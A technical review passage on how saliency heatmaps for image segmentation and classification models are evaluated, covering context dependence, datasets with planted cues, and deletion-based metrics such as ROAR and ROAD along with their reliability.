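Location scores are a valid way to evaluate a heatmap only if the model relies on the object alone, but several studies have found segmentation models that also depend on the object's surroundings. Some researchers have therefore tested heatmaps on images with planted cues.

### Lesions the network cannot find in isolation

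Multiple sclerosis causes lesions in the brain's white matter, which doctors track with MRI scans. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) trained a U-Net to label these lesions, then studied what the network needed to find each one. The training scans came from about 4,000 visits by 687 patients. Each visit produced a FLAIR scan, in which lesions are brighter than healthy white matter, and an MPRAGE scan, in which they are darker.

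To explain one lesion, the researchers computed the gradient of every output voxel in it with respect to every scan voxel. For each scan voxel, they kept the gradient with the largest absolute value, including its sign, and then averaged the results over 50 noisy copies of the scan, as in SmoothGrad. They chose the maximum because an average shrinks as lesions grow. For example, if a scan voxel affects only the 20 nearest output voxels, each with a gradient of 0.5, the average is 0.5 for a lesion of 20 voxels but 0.01 for a lesion of 1,000. The maximum is 0.5 for both.

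In FLAIR, the gradients were mostly positive inside the lesion and negative in the tissue around it. Brightening the lesion or darkening its surroundings would therefore raise the network's lesion score, which suggests that the network responds to contrast. MPRAGE showed the opposite pattern, with weaker gradients. The gradients did not reach zero until about 44 mm from the lesion's edge.

A more direct test used 178 lesions of 90 to 120 mm³, close to the average size. The researchers blanked out everything except the lesion, then restored the surrounding tissue in 25 steps, out to 25 mm. A lesion counted as detected if at least one of its voxels scored above 0.3. The network needed 7 mm of surrounding tissue to detect all 178 lesions, and its average score kept rising until 12 to 15 mm were visible. A spherical lesion of 105 mm³ would have a radius of about 2.9 mm, so adding 7 mm on every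 side would make the visible region 39 times the lesion's volume.

The 7 mm figure applies to the most demanding lesions. At 3 mm, some lesions already had high scores, while the network had not yet detected others. Blanking also creates an artificial edge, and the network may need several millimetres of tissue partly to keep that edge away from the lesion. But the gradients from scans with no blanked areas also point to the surrounding tissue.

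Spagnolo and colleagues also moved a clearly visible lesion to other places in the scans of ten patients. The network detected it in healthy white matter but not outside the skull, even when they moved 3 mm of its original surroundings with it. The lesion's exact position within the white matter seemed to matter little as long as it had brain tissue around it.

### Heatmaps of mistakes

The network made many errors, so the researchers could compare heatmaps for correct and incorrect output. They counted a detection as correct if it overlapped an annotated lesion at all. For comparison, they also made heatmaps for randomly placed spheres that contained neither an annotated nor a predicted lesion. The table gives the median highest value and median lowest value across the FLAIR heatmaps.

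| Explained volume | Number | Highest value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 3,050 | 1.997 | −0.639 |
| False detection | 1,818 | 1.630 | −0.522 |
| Missed lesion | 789 | 1.202 | −0.359 |
| Sphere without a lesion | 1,010 | 0.465 | −0.245 |

Missed lesions had much higher peaks than the empty spheres, so the network was responding to them, though too weakly to label them. All the differences between groups were statistically significant. However, some of the gap between correct and false detections could come from size, because a maximum over more output voxels tends to be higher. False detections would then have lower peaks if they tended to be smaller.

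Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting XAI maps to improve MS lesion segmentation and detection in MRI*, used such heatmaps to filter out false detections. They described each heatmap by 93 measures of intensity and texture and trained a simple classifier on about 21,000 detections. On the test scans, the classifier removed 1,055 of the 1,818 false detections but also 318 of the 3,050 correct ones. The share of detections that were correct rose from 63% to 78%, while the share of lesions found fell from 79% to 71%. The F1 score, which combines the two shares, rose from 0.70 to 0.75. Raising the network's detection threshold did not improve F1, and neither did a classifier that used only the highest and lowest heatmap values.

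The heatmaps therefore contain useful information about errors. The study does not show whether the same 93 measures, taken from the scan itself, would have worked equally well, and a useful heatmap need not be faithful. But the results do show a basic problem with treating annotated masks as correct explanations. A false detection has no annotated lesion, so there is no mask to compare its heatmap with. For this network, more than a third of all detections cannot be evaluated this way, including the ones a doctor would most want explained.

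### Finding the background inside the network

A heatmap can also hide a model's dependence on context. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues observe in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) that heatmaps for segmentation often resemble the predicted mask. For example, their heatmap for a bus covers the whole bus and adds little to what the mask already shows.

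They therefore explain each of the network's feature maps as a separate concept. Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier neurons, those neurons get relevances of 4 and 2. To make a heatmap for one concept, the method passes back only the relevance that goes through its feature map. For the bus, one important concept responded to wheels and another to the yellow and black of American school buses. For a horse jumping a hurdle, one concept responded to vertical bars and pointed to the hurdle.

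The context score of a concept is the average share of its positive relevance that lies outside the annotated mask, which equals 1 minus the average heat share. Other papers use the same quantity to grade heatmaps, but Dreyer and colleagues interpret heat outside the object as a property of the model.

To check this interpretation, they replaced the background with noise, grey or random colours, at full or half strength, and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. If the context scores are right, relevance should change most for concepts with high scores. The correlation was 0.55 for a U-Net trained on Cityscapes street scenes and 0.68 for DeepLabV3+ on VOC photographs. A cruder score, based on how strongly each feature map responded, correlated nearly as well (0.50 and 0.63) but greatly overestimated how much the concepts used the background.

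These correlations are moderate, and both sides of the comparison come from the same explanation method, because the check measures changes in relevance rather than in the predicted mask. The U-Net was also weak, with a mean IoU of only 0.35. In a separate test, the researchers switched off the most relevant feature maps and measured the effect on the output. On DeepLabV3+, the version of relevance propagation used for the context scores reached 2.52, while plain gradients reached 3.66 (higher is better).

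The most convincing test of context involved a model that draws boxes around objects. The model relied on concepts for dogs to detect frisbees, and it no longer found the frisbee in one photograph after the researchers removed the dog and filled the gap. Switching off the dog concepts lowered the frisbee score by about 6% when a dog was present and had no significant effect otherwise. The model also relied more on people to detect surfboards than on surfboards to detect people. This fits the training photographs, in which 97% of surfboards appeared with a person but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard.

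### What a low location score can mean

A low location score can therefore mean a poor heatmap or a good heatmap of a model that relies on context. A high score is also ambiguous, because a heatmap confined to a multiple sclerosis lesion would score perfectly even though the network in that study could not detect a lesion on a blank background.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scored a brain tumour classifier's heatmaps by heat share, adjusted for tumour size. The median was 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas, although the tumours were similar in size. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling there. The researchers suggest that the classifier may use these changes outside the annotated mask, in which case correct heatmaps would score lower. They did not test this, so the glioma heatmaps may simply be worse.

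Altering only the highlighted context, as in the off-target deletion test of Sakib and colleagues, is one way to check whether the model uses it. If the region score hardly changes, the heatmap probably highlights the wrong area, unless other parts of the scan contain the same evidence.

### Planting the answer

Another approach is to train a model on images in which the experimenter controls the useful context. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, by Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, did this for segmentation in 2019.

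Their method, grid saliency, starts with an image in which only the object is visible and the surroundings are a constant colour. It then looks for the smallest area of context that restores the original prediction:

$$M^*=\arg\min_M\;\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1+\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\max\big(f_c(x)_i-f_c(x_M)_i,\,0\big).$$

$R$ is the target region, $f_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$, and $x_M$ is the image with the context restored where the map $M$ is 1. The first term penalises restoring a large area, and the second is the average probability still missing in the target region. For the synthetic images, the map had 4 by 4 cells and $\lambda$ was 0.05. If the penalty adds up the cells, restoring one cell adds 0.05 to it, so the total falls only if the average probability rises by more than 0.05. When the object alone is enough for the original prediction, the best map is empty.

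The synthetic images are 64 by 64 pixels. Each contains one handwritten digit filled with a texture, and the upper and lower halves of the background have textures of their own. The model must outline the digit and identify it. Hoyer and colleagues made three kinds of training set:

- With no tie, every texture is equally likely to appear with every digit.
- With a weak tie, one texture always appears behind a particular digit, such as 2, but can also appear behind others.
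- With a strong tie, the texture appears only behind that digit.

The researchers tied each of the ten digits to each of five textures, in both weak and strong versions. The tied texture fills the upper or lower half at random, so a model cannot learn to rely on a fixed location.

A model might ignore the texture and recognise the digit by its shape, so they first checked that it had learned the tie between texture and digit. They ran the models on test images in which digits and textures were unrelated. IoU fell clearly for the digit tied to a texture, and fell further when the tie was strong. This happened with three different network designs. Without this check, nobody could tell whether a heatmap that ignored the texture was wrong.

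### Which methods found the texture

Hoyer and colleagues compared grid saliency with three gradient methods, averaging the gradient heatmaps over the same coarse cells. They measured the share of context heat that fell in the half of the background whose texture was tied to a digit; guessing would give 0.5. They also measured the total context heat, which should be higher for that digit than for the others.

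| Method | Share in the correct half | Context heat for tied and other digits |
|---|---|---|
| Grid saliency | Above 0.9 | Clearly higher for the tied digit |
| Integrated gradients | Slightly above 0.5 | High for the tied digit, but also for others |
| SmoothGrad | About 0.5 | No reliable difference |
| Plain gradient | About 0.5 | No reliable difference |

Grid saliency located the texture well with both weak and strong ties. Results for plain gradients and SmoothGrad depended heavily on the texture, and with some textures these methods highlighted the wrong half more than the correct one.

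This is much better evidence than a location score on photographs, because the researchers knew which context was informative and had shown that the models used it. But the test suits grid saliency, because the planted cue is a large area of background, which is what the method removes and restores. Each half is also exactly two rows of cells, so the method never had to find an irregular boundary.

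Heat in the other half is not necessarily wrong either. The texture can indicate that the digit is a 2 but not where it is, so a model has to compare the digit with the background next to it to draw the outline. Most digits extend into both halves, so a gradient heatmap may correctly show that the model uses background from both. Grid saliency largely avoids this issue by keeping the digit visible, trying five shades of grey for the blank background, and using the one that harms the prediction least.

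Grid saliency detects only context that supports a prediction, so it also missed a learned association that counted against one. Tying a texture to the digit 9 lowered IoU for the similar-looking 4 on the unrelated test images, probably because the models treated the texture as evidence of a 9. The heatmaps for 4 did not show this effect.

### From digits to street scenes

Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to DeepLabV3+ on 500 Cityscapes images. They totalled the saliency outside each object by the annotated class of the pixels and compared the totals with those for a plain band around the object. For riders, less of the saliency fell on roads, plants and buildings than in the band, and more fell on bicycles. For bicycles, it fell more on pavements than on roads.

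They also compared correct labels with mistakes. The table gives the share of context heat that fell on bicycles and buildings.

| Annotated class | Predicted class | On bicycles | On buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

This pattern suggests that the model uses a nearby bicycle to distinguish riders from pedestrians. In one image, it labelled the upper body of a pedestrian with a pushchair as a rider, and the heatmap highlighted the pushchair's handles, which look a little like handlebars.

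The evidence is weaker than for the digits because nobody had planted these cues. Hoyer and colleagues consider the results reasonable largely on grounds of plausibility, because they match what people would expect of a street scene. The difference between correct labels and mistakes could also reflect what the photographs contain. If the model mistakes riders for pedestrians mainly when the bicycle is hidden, those images have less bicycle to highlight, whatever the model relies on. The comparison with the plain band also used only 39 images for riders and 16 for motorcycles, partly because the researchers excluded small objects and images in which the search had failed to restore the prediction.

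A COCO photograph provides a more direct test. The model labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and grid saliency highlighted the surroundings. When the researchers removed the context, the model labelled the cow correctly, which shows that context caused the mistake, though only in this one image. The explanation would have failed if the heatmap had been compared with the cow's annotated mask.

### What a planted cue cannot settle

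The fall in IoU on the unrelated images proves that the models used the tied texture, but it does not prove that they used nothing else. They could combine it with the digit's shape, the digit's own texture or the brightness along its edges. A heatmap that highlights the planted cue is therefore right about that cue but may still be wrong about the rest of the image. The same is true of every dataset with planted cues, because the experimenter controls what the images contain but not everything the model learns from them.

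A method that works on the digits may not work on photographs. The synthetic images contain one object, and the cue covers half of the background. In a street scene, the useful context may be a thin handlebar surrounded by dozens of other objects, many of which usually appear together. If a road, a kerb and a parked car each provide enough evidence for the label "car", a method that looks for the smallest sufficient context can restore any one of them and leave out the others.

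Scan-like images with planted cues would be a useful intermediate step. For instance, a researcher could add a faint mark next to some artificial lesions and train the model to label only the marked ones. The relevant context would then be small and close to the object, as it may be in real scans.

### Known answers for other tasks

The best-known later dataset with known answers comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek. It uses 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple shapes on a plain grey surface. A model answers questions about the scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a good heatmap should highlight that sphere.

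This design avoids two problems with photographs. The background contains no useful information, so a model gains little by relying on it. The question determines which object matters, so a method cannot do well just by highlighting every object or the middle of the image. The evaluation also leaves the images unaltered, whereas a deletion test blanks out parts of them.

Even here, the correct explanation is sometimes debatable. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones. When the task is to count the objects to the left of a grey cube, for example, the relevant area could be the cube alone or the cube and the objects being counted. Arras and colleagues conclude that complex questions have no single correct answer mask, so they provide several, ranging from only the objects singled out in the question to every object in the scene.

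The masks also mark what someone would need to look at to answer the question, which may differ from what the model used. For example, a model may decide whether a sphere is tiny by comparing it with its neighbours. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the neighbours too and score lower on a simple question.

A comparable dataset for segmentation would need labels that depend on more than the object itself. The Triangle images that Hasany and colleagues used to test MiSuRe have this property because the target depends on how the pictures are arranged.

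*A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023) proposes a way to generate images with known explanations for image models in general. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023), which Miró-Nicolau also worked on, compares explanation methods on datasets of this kind. To check their datasets, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared the known explanations with heatmaps from real models and took the close agreement as confirmation. The agreement is encouraging, but the check risks circularity, because a dataset validated with heatmaps is no longer an independent test of those heatmaps.

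Hoyer and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the models' segmentations instead of their heatmaps. With a future dataset, researchers could extend that check to individual images by swapping the background texture while keeping the digit unchanged, and recording how far the region score falls. They could then compare each heatmap with the model's measured dependence on the texture in that image, which may be strong for a badly written 2 and negligible for a clear one.

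## Testing the metrics themselves

Few datasets contain planted cues, so most researchers still rely on deletion tests and similar metrics. Because these metrics can rank the same heatmaps differently, as in the study of aerial images, some researchers have tested the metrics, mostly on image classifiers.

### Four ways to remove a patch

Poolpol and colleagues compared several versions of the deletion test using their breast MRI model, which classifies a scan of one breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The model doesn't segment images, so applying the results to segmentation is an inference. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

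The network divides each slice of the scan into patches. The researchers ranked the patches by importance, removed them in steps of 5% and recorded the model's confidence. They removed patches in four ways:

- Black patches had an intensity ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans.
- White patches had an intensity ten standard deviations above the mean.
- Minimum-intensity patches had the darkest value in the same scan.
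- Attention masking left the pixels alone but stopped the network from using the patch.

The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention maps with gradients.

| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
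| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with black patches. The black patches probably made the model fail almost immediately. Even the random ranking scored close to 1/3 with them. The scores are averages over the three classes, so a model that gave every damaged scan the same three probabilities, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, would score 1/3 whatever the scans contained.

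In this table, changing the replacement strategy affected the gaps between methods much more than their order, although Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the strategy. Grad-SAM always outperformed HiResCAM. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swapped places, but their 95% confidence intervals overlapped every time.

The researchers kept the step at 5% but compared the whole curve with its first 30%. With attention masking, the two leading methods tied on the whole deletion curve, while Gradient Attention Rollout led on the first 30%, with 0.110 against 0.117. Grad-CAM led on insertion, with 0.637 against 0.621. The intervals for these scores overlap too.

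The researchers also say that the choice between the predicted and the annotated class can affect results, but they didn't compare the two. Instead, they averaged each gradient method's heatmaps over the three classes, to make the comparison with plain attention maps fairer, since those maps don't belong to any class. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, far more than the uncertainty, and the method fell from joint first to last.

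The same problem could arise in segmentation if a researcher compared an attention map for the whole image with a Seg-Grad-CAM heatmap for one organ. The Seg-Grad-CAM heatmap might score higher just because it explains the organ that the region score measures.

### Damage or lost evidence

A network learns from ordinary images, so its output is hard to predict when part of an image is blacked out. If the score falls, the blackout may have removed evidence the network used, or the unfamiliar black region may itself have lowered the score.

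*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* reports that covering part of a field with a black rectangle raised a classifier's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. It also notes that zero is a poor replacement value in satellite images with infrared bands, because some radiation is always present. CT scans have a similar problem. Brioso and colleagues used the density of air, which is a normal value in a scan but not in the middle of a liver.

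A random heatmap that highlights the same total area is a fair comparison only if removing its highlighted pixels damages the image in a similar way. The damage can depend on the shape of the holes as well as their total area, and removing one solid block changes the image very differently from removing scattered pixels.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which tests a network on images with missing pixels only after training it on similar images. A researcher makes a heatmap for every training and test image, removes the top-ranked pixels from each image, and trains a new network on the altered training images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels contained information that it could not get from the remaining ones.

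The benchmark takes a lot of computation because it trains five networks for each combination of heatmap method and amount removed. Comparing eight methods at five removal levels would mean training 200 networks.

A bigger problem is that the new network may use different evidence from the original. Suppose a model recognises cyclists only by their wheels, and a faithful heatmap highlights the wheels. A model retrained on images without the wheels could learn to use the handlebars and stay accurate, so the heatmap would get a poor score. According to the benchmark's paper, accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone.

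*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a heatmap that reveals nothing about the model can get a better ROAR score than a faithful one. In its example, an image has two pixels and the label depends only on the first, but some models rely on the second. A faithful heatmap highlights whichever pixel the model uses. A heatmap that always highlights the first pixel scores better because removing that pixel always destroys the information about the label.

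Retraining also lets the network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how strong this cue can be. They trained a network only on maps of which pixels a heatmap method would remove from images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. With one method, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

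They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the map of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape and position of the holes, and the third is the part of that information that the altered image hides.

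For example, suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right, with equal probability. The heatmap correctly highlights the object, and the background contains no information about the side. The first term is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. If the holes are black, the network can detect them, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The network still gets every answer right, so the heatmap seems worthless. If an invisible repair hides the holes, the third term is 1 bit, the total is 0, and the network does no better than chance.

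### Filling gaps from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues therefore proposed ROAD, "remove and debias", which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\sum_{\text{direct}}x+\tfrac1{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}x.$$

The program treats neighbouring pixels that are also missing as unknowns in a system of equations, which it solves for the whole gap. It then adds a little noise to make the repair harder to detect.

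The ROAD paper ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When a constant value replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01 after retraining. With ROAD's fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, so ROAD skips retraining. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

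ROAD tends to favour smooth heatmaps, which is a weakness because blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the model. When Song and colleagues blurred heatmaps before testing them, the average score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD.

These improvements are not necessarily wrong, because blurring may remove noise and so rank the pixels better, although it adds no information. But another of their ROAR experiments is harder to defend. They removed half of each photograph in a bird dataset, either as random pixels or as one random rectangle. Accuracy was 71% with random pixels and 28% with the rectangle, though neither choice depended on the model.

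Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, show how much this can affect rankings. They tested eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients, which produces scattered dots, came first on an ordinary deletion test but seventh on ROAD. SmoothGrad came last on ROAD with 0.447, but blurring its heatmaps improved this to 0.185, better than all but two of the other methods.

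This is probably because the fill can reconstruct a scattered dot almost perfectly from neighbouring pixels but can't recover the detail lost in a large gap. A low ROAD score may therefore mean that the highlighted pixels were redundant, even if the network was sensitive to them.

### When the gap crosses an outline

These studies all used classifiers. In segmentation, the model must also label the missing pixels, and this probably makes both approaches harder to use.

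If a heatmap highlights exactly the kidney in every scan, ROAR removes those pixels and leaves kidney-shaped holes. A retrained model could then get a perfect Dice score by labelling the holes as kidney, which would make the heatmap seem useless.

With ROAD, the fill can move the predicted outline. Suppose a kidney has a brightness of 1, the background has a brightness of 0, and the test removes a strip four pixels wide along a straight stretch of the border. Apart from the added noise, the fill is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, whatever was there before. If a model draws the outline where brightness crosses 0.5, the outline runs down the middle of the strip. It moves inwards by two pixels if the whole strip belonged to the kidney, and outwards by two if none of it did. The change in Dice then reflects the fill more than the evidence the model used.

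Inside a large organ, the fill looks much like the organ, so the model may still label the area correctly and the removed pixels will seem unimportant. Black pixels in the same place might make the model drop the label. The choice of fill could therefore determine whether the interior or the edge of an organ appears to matter more.

Attention masking doesn't solve this either, because a segmentation model still has to label a patch it can't use. Leaving the target region intact avoids the problem, but then the test can't show which parts of the object matter.

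### How consistent are the scores?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested metrics with methods from psychology. They treated each image as a judge that ranks heatmap methods by their scores, then measured how well the judges agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable.

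The experiment used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, four heatmap methods and an edge detector. The highest alpha was 0.48, for a deletion test that replaced 100 pixels with the average colour, so disagreement between images was still about half what chance would predict. With random colours, alpha fell to 0.22.

When alpha is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to how well it will do on the next image. A low alpha doesn't prove that the metric is faulty, since one heatmap method may really work better for frogs and another for trucks.

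The order of removal mattered as well. Gradient times input did best with average-colour replacement when the most important pixels were removed first, but it came last when the least important were removed first. The edge detector, which doesn't use the model, was among the best in the second case. It gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, which a classifier often doesn't need.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* tested ten metrics, two from each of five types, on classifiers of aerial and satellite images. A reliable metric should barely change after a small disturbance that leaves the predicted class the same, but should react when a disturbance changes the class. The study combined four checks of this kind into a score from 0 to 1.

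| Type of metric | Reliability of the two metrics |
|---|---|
| Stability after small changes to the image | 0.79 and 0.68 |
| Response to random weights or a different class | 0.68 and 0.60 |
| Simplicity | 0.63 and 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 and 0.56 |
| Location | 0.52 and 0.51 |

Location metrics did worst partly because a single class, such as forest, can fill the whole image. Every heatmap then gets a perfect location score, even after the model's prediction changes. Sky or road could cause a similar problem in segmentation.

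The settings also affected reliability. One faithfulness metric removes segments of the image and replaces them with an average value. It scored 0.75 when the least important segments were removed first and 0.64 when the most important were removed first. Using black instead of the average lowered the 0.64 to 0.61.

A reliable metric is not necessarily valid, as noted in the study. The stability metric with a reliability of 0.68 ranked random heatmaps above all five real methods on two of the three datasets. On one of those two, the random heatmaps scored 0.84 and the best real method scored 0.69.

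### Noise or different properties

Two metrics can disagree because at least one of them is noisy or because they measure different properties. Repeating each test on new images helps tell these causes apart. If a metric's ranking keeps changing, the disagreement may be noise. If both rankings stay the same but contradict each other, the metrics are measuring different properties or one has a consistent bias.

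The results of Vandersmissen and Oramas mostly suggest that the metrics measure different properties. Changing the fill value, or removing small squares instead of single pixels, made little difference to which images scored well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 for the settings they report. But the four methods that did best on insertion did worst on deletion, and pointing-game scores had almost no relation to most other metrics.

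They also report correlations of about −0.7 between insertion and deletion, and conclude that the two tests define a good explanation in opposite ways. This is less convincing than the rankings because the correlations are calculated across images, not methods. A photograph that the model recognises confidently tends to have a large area under both curves. A large area is a good score for insertion but a bad one for deletion, so the tests would seem to disagree even if they ranked the heatmap methods identically.

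*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives a theoretical account of why these criteria disagree. Researchers may have different concepts of faithfulness, formalize the same concept in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. The paper argues that the second reason best explains why the criteria it examines differ.

It argues that a heatmap has no definite meaning. Highlighting a dog's head could mean that the model needs the head, that the head alone is enough, or that darkening the head would lower the score by a certain amount. Deletion tests the first claim, insertion and retention test the second, and infidelity tests the third. As in the train example, one of these claims can be true and another false for the same heatmap.

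The paper therefore recommends choosing a criterion that suits the explanation's purpose, and reporting and explaining that choice. Its main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the first two would lower the score by 4 points, so listing them might be more useful to the applicant.

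If a developer suspects that a tumour segmentation model relies on text printed on the scan, a deletion test is suitable because it shows what happens when the text is removed. Finding the smallest part of the scan that still produces the same outline requires a retention test.

This account covers only tests of a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR. It also leaves open whether the choice of fill is part of the definition of faithfulness or a source of measurement error. For the black patches in the breast scans, measurement error seems more likely, because few people would want to know how a model responds to impossible intensities.

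### What a report should state

No single setting is right for every purpose, but readers need enough detail to judge a result. For a segmentation heatmap, a sound report should state:

- the region score, whether the target region comes from the predicted or the annotated mask, and whether the score includes the removed pixels
- the replacement value, the order of removal and the size of each step, with results for at least one other replacement
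- the area that each heatmap highlights, which should be the same for every method, and how smooth the heatmaps are, as Song and colleagues recommend
- the scores of random heatmaps with the same area and similar shapes, and of trivial ones such as an edge map or a copy of the predicted mask
- the number of images and patients, the spread of the scores, and how often one method beats another on the same image

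If the test removes whole regions, the report should also include how the researchers chose them, because that choice greatly changed the scores in the CT study.

Comparing methods on the same images also gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose two methods have average deletion drops of 0.40 and 0.36 on 100 scans from different patients, each with a standard deviation of 0.20. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 0.36 to 0.44 and 0.32 to 0.40, which overlap. But if the per-scan difference has a standard deviation of only 0.05, the interval for the average difference is about 0.03 to 0.05, and the first method is clearly better on this test. Poolpol and colleagues report only separate intervals, so the difference between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout may be more reliable than the overlap suggests.
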